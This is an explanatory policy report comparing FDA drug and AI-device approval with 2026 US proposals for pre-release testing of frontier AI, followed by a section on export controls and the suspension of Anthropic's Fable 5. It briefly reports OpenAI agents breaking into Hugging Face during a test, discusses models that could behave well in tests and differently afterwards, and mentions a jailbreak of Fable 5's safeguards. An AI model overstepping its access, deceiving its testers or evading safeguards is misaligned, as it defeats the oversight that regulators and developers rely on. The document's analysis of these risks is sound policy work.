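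Critics objected that drug discovery was slowing anyway. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) tested this by comparing the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. By that comparison, the amendments did real damage, but something else caused a large part of the decline.

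Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is also open to doubt. He based it on sales, reasoning that doctors would stop prescribing a drug that didn't work. The 1962 amendments also led to a review of drugs that the FDA had let onto the market since 1938, and by 1984 the review had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, including many that doctors had been prescribing for years.

Large trials catch mistakes that smaller ones miss. In 2017 the FDA published 22 cases in which promising Phase 2 results did not hold up in Phase 3. Torcetrapib, a Pfizer heart drug, raised "good" cholesterol by more than 70%, which gave doctors reason to expect fewer heart attacks. In a Phase 3 trial of about 15,000 people, 93 patients who took the drug died, compared with 59 of those who did not take it. If Pfizer had been able to sell torcetrapib on the cholesterol results alone, millions of people might have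 taken it.

Delays in approval also cause deaths. From 1992 the FDA charged companies fees, hired more reviewers and accepted deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe took away at most 56,000. The AI Now Institute warns that the same fees give industry leverage over its regulator.

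How strict the FDA should be probably depends on the disease. Drug trials usually accept a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm from approving useless drugs against the harm from rejecting good ones. They found that the best chance to accept was between 24% and 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and under 2% for prostate cancer, which is stricter than current practice. The FDA already makes some allowance for serious illnesses by approving some drugs on a "surrogate endpoint", a measurement such as tumour size that should predict whether patients will live longer (FDA, *Drug Development and Review Definitions*). Such predictions can be wrong, as they were for torcetrapib.

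### AI devices and approval by resemblance

The FDA also reviews software that diagnoses or treats disease, but seldom as strictly as drugs. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counted 1,614 AI devices on the agency's list in September 2026, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The devices reached the market by three routes.

| Route | What the company must show | AI devices |
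|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale | 1,553 |
| De Novo review | A new kind of device with low or moderate risk is safe and effective | 40 |
| Premarket approval | Clinical evidence shows that a high-risk device is safe and effective | 21 |

Only the last route resembles drug approval, and just over 1% of AI devices have taken it. The FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* leaves out devices until the agency has published a summary of its decision, so the true total is somewhat higher than 1,614.

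Two programs that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina show how the De Novo and 510(k) routes connect. IDx-DR was the first of its kind, so it had no older device to be compared with. The FDA authorised it through De Novo review in 2018, after its maker had tested it on 900 patients in ordinary clinics. A competitor, EyeArt, obtained 510(k) clearance in 2020 by comparison with IDx-DR. EyeArt was therefore compared with a device that had been through a trial, but other clearances trace back to a device that nobody tested on patients. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, point out that a company may base its comparison on a device that another manufacturer has voluntarily recalled.

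The share of AI devices backed by clinical trials depends on what counts as a trial. Windecker and colleagues examined 903 devices and found that some kind of clinical performance study was reported for 56%, while 24% were explicitly reported to have none. A performance study may consist of running the software on old scans. Randomised trials were reported for only 12 devices, or 1.3%, though the design of about half of the studies was not specified.

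In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition. They could link only 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial, and only three to a trial that measured patient outcomes such as death or stroke. They found the trials through the FDA's summaries, so they will have missed any that the summaries don't mention, and 2.5% is probably too low.

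A program that measures the size of a heart chamber may not need a trial that counts deaths. The case for such a trial is much stronger when software decides whose scan a doctor reads first, because even accurate software can lead to worse care if staff ignore it or trust it too much. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed 67% of cases while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. That program had not gone through FDA review, so its failures are better evidence of the danger of skipping approval than of the weakness of 510(k).

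### Do untested devices fail more often?

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times higher for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjusting for company type, year and medical specialty.

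A later paper, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), suggests a smaller effect. Manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical study and 7.8% of those without one. But machines with built-in AI had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone, and some of those recalls had nothing to do with AI. After adjusting for such differences, the paper estimated that a typical device had a 3.7% risk of recall within a year with a clinical study and a 4.9% risk without one. The margins of error were wide and overlapped heavily.

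Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, since a careful company may recall a product that another would keep selling. The two studies make it plausible that testing before sale prevents some failures, but they cannot show that requiring trials would have prevented these particular failures.

### The gap between Europe and the United States

Critics of the FDA say that it keeps useful AI from American patients. One example is *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, a RealClearHealth opinion piece by two doctors with ties to Harrison.ai, an AI company whose petition for an easier route the FDA had rejected. According to figures it cites, 97% of AI devices for eye care were available in the EU and only 8% in the United States, and the FDA had authorised just one of 26 AI pathology products on sale in Europe and Britain.

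*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) found 36 products for analysing eye images that were approved in the EU, Australia or the United States. Thirty-five were approved in the EU and three in the United States, but only six of the 28 manufacturers were American, and some of the others may never have applied to the FDA. Ten of the 35 products approved in the EU were in its lowest risk class, where manufacturers generally certify their own products. Seven of the 36 had no published evidence of how well they worked.

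Two products in the same data, IDx-DR and EyeArt, were approved in both Europe and the United States, which gives a better measure of delay. IDx-DR could be used in Europe from 2013 and EyeArt from 2015, each five years earlier than in the United States. Two products are too few to generalise from, but five years is a long wait for people who are losing their sight.

The pathology comparison is weaker. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* (Matthews, McGenity and colleagues, 2024) covers products on the European and British markets, so it leaves out any sold only in the United States. Manufacturers had certified 24 of the 26 products themselves under old EU rules. Only 11 had been tested in a peer-reviewed study on data from outside the place where they were developed. Newer EU rules put similar software in a higher risk class and require an outside body to review the evidence,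 which should narrow the gap with the United States. The gap had not closed by July 2026, when *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* listed four FDA-authorised products and a larger number in Europe.

Europe's lead therefore consists of both earlier access to good products and access to products that nobody independent had checked. Neither review measured whether this made European patients healthier.

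The opinion piece also criticises how approval works for software that does many things at once. Harrison.ai's chest X-ray program can identify 124 findings abroad, but the FDA has authorised it for only five. Approving each use separately becomes slow and expensive when a product has 124 uses, and a chatbot has far more. According to Mesko, as of September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In August the FDA (2026) asked the public how it should evaluate such devices.

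## Could a general-purpose AI model be approved before release?

No US law requires a developer to obtain safety approval before it releases a frontier model. Since 2023, academics, senators and AI companies have proposed requiring such approval, and in 2026 some of the proposals became detailed enough to compare. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of them.

### From licences to blocking powers

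In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. At the same hearing, the psychologist Gary Marcus asked for a regulator like the FDA. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) said such an agency would need safety standards, a register where officials could see which frontier models companies were building, and enforcement powers, possibly including licences. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline in which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models. Developers would have had to test their models before release, manage the models' risks and report incidents.

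Support for licensing then weakened. Altman told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval for releases would be disastrous for American leadership in AI, and the states passed laws that mostly made developers publish their safety plans. In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that the company backed these milder laws because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A strict law, he argues, might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

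Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. His essay's main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities showed that frontier models pose serious risks to cybersecurity.

### The 2026 proposals

Amodei's plan would require developers to submit models above a compute threshold to outside testers. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. They would examine four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If they found unacceptable risks, the government could block a model's release. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants FAA-style testing for frontier AI releases* puts the threshold at 10^25 operations, with alternative triggers of $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion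 in AI research spending.

OpenAI's blueprint, published eight days earlier, would also make testing compulsory, but nobody could veto a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models and recommend precautions. The developer would then make its own decision and publish the findings with its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a line-by-line critique of the blueprint, concludes that an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is not really a gate. Before 1962, drug companies could also sell a new drug if the FDA missed its deadline, but the FDA could refuse permission before then.

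Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in June. Large developers would have to hire a private "independent verification organization", licensed by CAISI's director, to examine them every six months. The verifier would check whether the developer's precautions were enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The draft does not require a favourable report before release.

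On 23 July Obernolte introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill keeps the verifiers but only for the very largest developers. It also adds an emergency power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model's development, internal use or release after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. A verifier that discovered such a risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours.

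Senators were meanwhile negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block models it judged unsafe, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The commerce secretary could also ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

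*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place, and would permanently ban superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors define superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Depending on how a court read "broad range", that could cover models already on sale.

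| Proposal | What triggers review | Who tests, and for what | Who can block a model | How the developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10^25 operations, or high AI revenue or research spending | Government or authorised private testers, for four named risks | The government | Unspecified protection against arbitrary or political decisions |
| OpenAI | "Most capable" models, with no figure given | CAISI, for severe risks and the quality of safeguards | Nobody | No need, as the developer decides |
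| Great American AI Act draft | 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | Licensed private verifiers, for benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk | Nobody, though the Attorney General can sue over violations | In court, if sued |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | 10^26 operations; verifiers only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Licensed private verifiers, to the same standard | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Hearing, then federal court |
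| Senate talks | Most advanced capabilities | Under dispute; reasonable precautions against catastrophe | The government | Federal court |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | All advanced AI development | A new agency, under rules it would write | The new agency, with superintelligence banned outright | No procedure in the sponsors' summary |

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate talks had stalled by late September. The senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee later published a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

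The proposals also differ on what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary has to justify an emergency order, so a developer can keep using a model that nobody can show is dangerous. The Sanders and Casar bill instead stops development until a regulator is ready to review it. Amodei seems to support both approaches. The essay compares models to aircraft and would block those that "do not meet high standards of safety", which suggests that developers must prove their models are safe. But the more detailed list of proposals lets the government act only once it has determined that a model poses unacceptable risks. If testers could not say with confidence whether a model was safe, the first version would block its release and the second would allow it.

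### Where the comparison with medicines holds

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked whether an approval system like the one for drugs could work for frontier AI. Carpenter is a political scientist who had already written a long history of the FDA. In their account, the regulator can demand good tests because it can refuse approval, and the test results then inform its decision. Companies also test more than they otherwise would, since the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than they do. A company with more products in development also has reason to behave well, because it will soon need the same regulator's approval again. That incentive should be strong for AI developers, who release new models often.

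The system depends on conditions that the drug industry largely meets. Frontier AI meets some of them only in part.

| Regulators need to know | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the product is | A particular molecule | A model that developers and customers can keep altering |
| Which companies to watch | The sponsor that applies for approval | A few large developers, but cheaper training could add many small ones |
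| Which harms to test for | Familiar ones such as liver damage, with established measurements | Some familiar harms, and others that nobody may have imagined |
| Whether companies ran the tests properly | Trials are registered and involve hospitals and outside scientists | Developers disclose their tests unevenly and incompletely |
| Whether anyone is avoiding review | Insurers and doctors make unapproved drugs hard to sell | Big training runs are visible to data centres, but small or foreign ones may escape notice |

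Carpenter and Ezell thought the two most serious obstacles were the difficulty of enforcing the rules on testing and release and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Without such indicators, a regulator cannot use the large samples and well-defined harms that drug approval relies on. Carpenter and Ezell also noted that even the FDA struggles to make companies finish their tests. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, the companies had completed only 26 of the 85 further studies they had promised.

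Carpenter and Ezell did not conclude that approval is impossible. The first general US drug law, in 1906, let officials remove bad medicines from sale but not review them beforehand. Review came about three decades later, after scandals and advances in pharmacology, and the modern clinical trial took longer still. Regulators might similarly learn what to ask of AI developers by starting with lighter rules. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst accidents might happen before regulators have learned enough, and might be hard to recover from.

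Enforcement looks more feasible than it did in 2024 because of the European Commission's new powers and the American disclosure laws, but measuring catastrophic risk remains the harder problem.

### Testing a product that has no single use

The FDA could accept the side effects of the AIDS drug AZT because it knew what the drug was for. A reviewer of a frontier model, by contrast, would have to weigh benefits and risks for hospitals, law firms, hobbyists and many users nobody has thought of yet.

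The two House bills require this kind of weighing. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion of benefits, and the worst accident it might contribute to would cost $10 trillion. If the chance of that accident is one in 1,000, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes. At one in 400, the expected harm is $25 billion and the model fails. No existing test could distinguish these two probabilities, so verifiers applying the standard would rely heavily on judgement.

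The usual reply is to test for specific dangerous capabilities without weighing the model's overall benefits and risks. Testers might check whether a model can find and exploit an unknown flaw in widely used software, or guide an inexperienced person through the difficult steps of growing a virus. They would test with the model's safeguards both on and off, since a determined user may get around them. They don't need to know anything about the hospital or law firm where the model will be used. Anthropic's four risk areas follow this approach.

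Such tests are better at finding a capability than at ruling one out. A model that can't hack a system during testing might be able to after a customer connects it to better tools. The approach also ignores ordinary harm. A model could show no dangerous capability in any weapons or cyberattack test and still put the wrong dose in a patient's discharge letter. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint defines safety so narrowly that it excludes fraud, discrimination and invasions of privacy. That seems acceptable if other laws cover those harms, but telling a hospital that such a model had been "approved" would be misleading.

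### What would count as passing?

Researchers can count deaths in a trial of a heart drug, but there is no agreed equivalent for loss of human control over an AI system. Khan finds the same gap for "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

As in drug trials, even a harm that testers can define may be too rare for them to find. If a model has probability *p* of behaving dangerously in each test, its chance of passing all *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So after 30,000 tests without a failure, testers could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about one in 10,000. At that rate, a model that handles 100 million requests a day could fail 10,000 times a day.

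The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training might teach an advanced model to behave well in tests and differently afterwards. Testers also tend to check only the scenarios they can imagine. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators ran stress tests that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

China shows that a government can review general-purpose AI before release if it tests for something easy to measure. Since August 2023, companies there have had to register public chatbots with the internet regulator, and in practice they wait for its agreement before launching. Under a technical standard from 2024, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. Much of the forbidden content is political. A model could meet this standard and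 still be good at hacking, so the Chinese system suggests that pre-release review is workable but is weaker evidence that it prevents catastrophes.

A regulator with no agreed pass mark could also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. The developer must explain why its evidence is sufficient, so the regulator does not have to devise the right test in advance. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

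Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), described four arguments an AI developer could make that a model is safe. The simplest is that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. If it is capable, the developer can argue that controls such as monitoring would prevent one, or that the model would behave well even if the controls failed. The fourth is to rely on the judgement of another AI system that has earned trust. A regulator can check the first argument with capability tests, but the others get much harder to check as models become more capable.

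A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI developer with billions of dollars at stake in a release would be at least as tempted to assume its model was safe. Reviewers would need enough expertise, and enough access to the model, to try to prove the developer wrong.

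### Changes after release and dangers before it

A drug molecule does not change after approval, but developers retrain their AI models, add features and connect them to new tools. Customers can also alter the models, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that most customers could test an altered model as thoroughly as a developer could. Requiring approval for every change would be impractical, but if no changes needed approval, a developer could get a weak model approved and make it more capable later.

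The Great American AI Act draft tries to separate minor changes from "substantial" ones. A developer would have to publish a new report if, for example, it added a feature that called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. If the verifier decided that one of its earlier findings no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the government. The FRONTIER Act would give a new official in the Commerce Department 180 days to define a substantial change.

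A regulator could also approve some changes to a model in advance, as the FDA can for medical devices. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so that the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. This approach would suit routine updates to a model but would not help much with abilities the developer did not expect.

A more basic weakness of approval at release is that a model can do damage before then. A failed drug does no harm in storage, but a thief who copies an unreleased model can run it. Developers also use new models internally, often to write code and do research, before customers get them. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have prevented the break-in.

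Several of the proposals address this. Amodei wants developers to meet strong security standards, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders cover development and internal use. After the July break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add model containment rules to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

The AI equivalent of the FDA's check before human trials would be permission to train a large model or to start using it internally. Before the model was trained, a regulator would have nothing to test, so it would mainly assess the company. It could inspect the company's security, its plans for containing the model and its record with earlier models.

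### Inspecting companies and licensing the inspectors

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, has suggested regularly assessing whole companies. Bank supervisors already work this way, continually examining a bank's accounts and controls rather than approving each loan. Company assessments don't have to wait for a release, so they can cover internal use, security and the many small updates that a release-by-release system would miss. They could also reveal that a company habitually ignores its own test results, which a review of any single model might not show.

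Supervision on that scale takes a lot of people. Carpenter and Ezell cite more than 60,000 bank examiners in US government agencies in 2022. There are far fewer frontier developers than banks, but few experts can examine them, and AI companies pay such experts very well. Supervisors who examine a company every six months may also give it a clean report shortly before it releases its most dangerous model. Company assessments therefore seem better as an addition to model testing than as a replacement.

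One answer to the shortage of staff is to license private regulators. The government would decide what counts as safe enough, private organisations would compete to check that developers meet that standard, and each developer would have to hire one of them. Hadfield and Clark set out this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), and the verifiers in the House bills are based on it. Private firms could pay higher salaries than the government and develop new tests faster. Under the Great American AI Act draft, an applicant for a verifier's licence would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain its methods. A verifier would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete or if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards.

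The obvious problem is that developers would choose their own inspectors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment on this problem with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally a factory picked and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

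Smoke is easier to measure than catastrophic risk, so AI auditors could more easily slant their conclusions. The House bills let developers choose their verifiers, though they include conflict-of-interest rules or reviews of the verifiers' independence. Assigning verifiers at random and paying them centrally would be a fairly cheap improvement. Khan questions whether private verifiers are necessary, since there are only about five frontier developers and the government could assess them itself.

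### Incumbents, delay and open weights

Critics of approval often suspect the motives of companies that ask for it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's essay would revive accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its dominance. A large company can spread the cost of testing over billions of dollars of sales, while a start-up may have to pay before it has sold anything. The usual answer is to exempt small developers, as the FRONTIER Act does by requiring verifiers only for companies with at least $10 billion of recent AI spending. This protects most start-ups, but the few that grow large enough to challenge the leaders would face the full cost at that point.

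Large developers can also influence a regulator by helping to write its tests. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it evaluates. Khan accepts that those companies have much of the expertise, but argues that the regulator should publish its methods, have outsiders check them and keep the final say. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allies including Consumer Reports urged the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set the standards.

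A regulator with more independence from companies could still be too close to politicians. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the bill's main regulator without Senate confirmation. An administration might favor a friendly company or block a critic's model. The expiry dates, the hearing and the right to go to court are the bill's main protections against this.

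Delay also does harm. If a new model would help software companies find flaws in their products, every month of review leaves those flaws open longer. OpenAI would let a developer proceed when CAISI misses its deadline, which removes the check when the regulator is busiest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. More staff would also reduce delays, as they did at the FDA after 1992. The House draft authorises $100 million a year for CAISI, but Khan expects the difficulty of hiring experts to limit it more than the cost of running the tests.

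Open-weight models are the hardest case. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download it, change it and run it privately. Researchers and small companies value this freedom, and it makes the largest developers less dominant. But a regulator cannot ground a published model as the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, and users can train its safeguards away. The Great American AI Act draft lists publishing a model's weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment. That assessment would have to assume someone will remove the safeguards, so a model that is safe enough to offer as a supervised service might be too dangerous to publish.

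A developer abroad could still publish a model that no American regulator had seen. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that countries would need to coordinate their rules for AI much more closely than they have for medicines. They find some encouragement in the history of drug regulation, where Europe began with looser standards than the United States and gradually tightened them. But that took decades, and unapproved models can cross borders more easily than unapproved drugs because people can download them.

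## Can AI be controlled like a weapon?

Drug and aircraft regulators decide whether a product is safe enough to sell, while laws on weapons mostly deal with who may have them. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that kept government testing of AI models voluntary. Ten days later his government used export law against Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off for customers worldwide.

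### What weapons laws presume

An American company needs a State Department licence to sell missiles abroad. Missiles are made to destroy things, so the law treats every sale as dangerous, and the company must tell officials who the buyer is and how the buyer will use them.

The Commerce Department regulates exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A triggered spark gap, for example, is a fast electrical switch that can help break up kidney stones or detonate a nuclear weapon. The law presumes that such goods are harmless with most buyers and dangerous with a few, so whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the purpose, and most American exports need none.

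The department can also require a licence immediately by writing to a single company, without publishing a rule. Officials have regularly used these "is informed" letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

Under the "deemed export" rule, quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country, even if the technology never crosses a border. For example, an engineer in Texas exports controlled designs to India by giving them to an Indian colleague who is on a temporary visa. The rule is based on a presumption that people may take knowledge home, and officials need no evidence that this colleague would.

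Weapons law also governs a country's own forces. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Military lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon (one bans blinding lasers, for example), whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at military targets. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military has reviewed new weapons in a similar way since the 1970s.

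Article 36 does not presume that a new weapon is unlawful. The state that wants the weapon carries out the review, usually in secret, and considers how its own trained forces would normally use it. If an army adapted a general-purpose model to choose targets for drones, its lawyers would have to review that use. But they would not have to consider every possible misuse, and misuse by strangers is the main worry about a model sold to the public. Export control is therefore a more relevant comparison for commercial AI.

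### A voluntary order

The White House first considered a stricter approach that would have put the burden of proof on developers. On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said officials were studying an order under which AI models that might create security weaknesses would be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

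But the draft order that followed expressly ruled out reading it as authority for compulsory licences. Trump still cancelled the signing an hour beforehand because the order might slow innovation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*. The lawyer Rebecca Wiley notes in *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) that officials had earlier considered a 90-day government review and cut it to 30 days.

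On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It tells agencies to devise classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

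Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing or "preclearance" requirement for new models. This only stops officials from using the order's testing scheme as a basis for licensing. A later clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power to require export licences.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

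Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before exporting either model to any destination or giving access to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everybody. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that the company had 90 minutes to do so.

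Lutnick did not explain the threat in the letter, but David Sacks, a Trump adviser, gave the government's account the next day. He said that a trusted partner had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The administration had then acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. The partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Some reports added that officials feared a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the flaw, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* cautions that this claim rests on anonymous sources.

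In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws. It argued that withdrawing models over such jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet prevent them all. Anthropic later tested other models, including its own older ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models could find the same flaws.

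Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small. But if its tests were right, the directive took away something a determined attacker could still get elsewhere. The government's stronger argument would be that one successful jailbreak made others more likely, and that the next might expose abilities no other model had.

### The terms of the return

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). Fable 5 stayed offline.

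Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. He could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

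Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts more harmless programming work. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with computing power for testing them. Trump had made such cooperation voluntary four weeks earlier, but it became part of how Anthropic recovered from an export ban.

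### Is using a model an export?

A model's weights are the clearest thing for export law to control. The Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models on the control list in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. But Fable 5's customers sent questions to Anthropic's computers and got answers back, without ever receiving the model's weights.

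The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if existing law already covered such access. Lutnick also relied on a provision about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet his letter applied to every foreigner. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June.

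The government could argue that access to a model can reveal its technology indirectly. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is unconvincing because the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

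The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests another argument, that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. That would justify keeping those answers from foreigners. It would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

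### A licensing system in disguise

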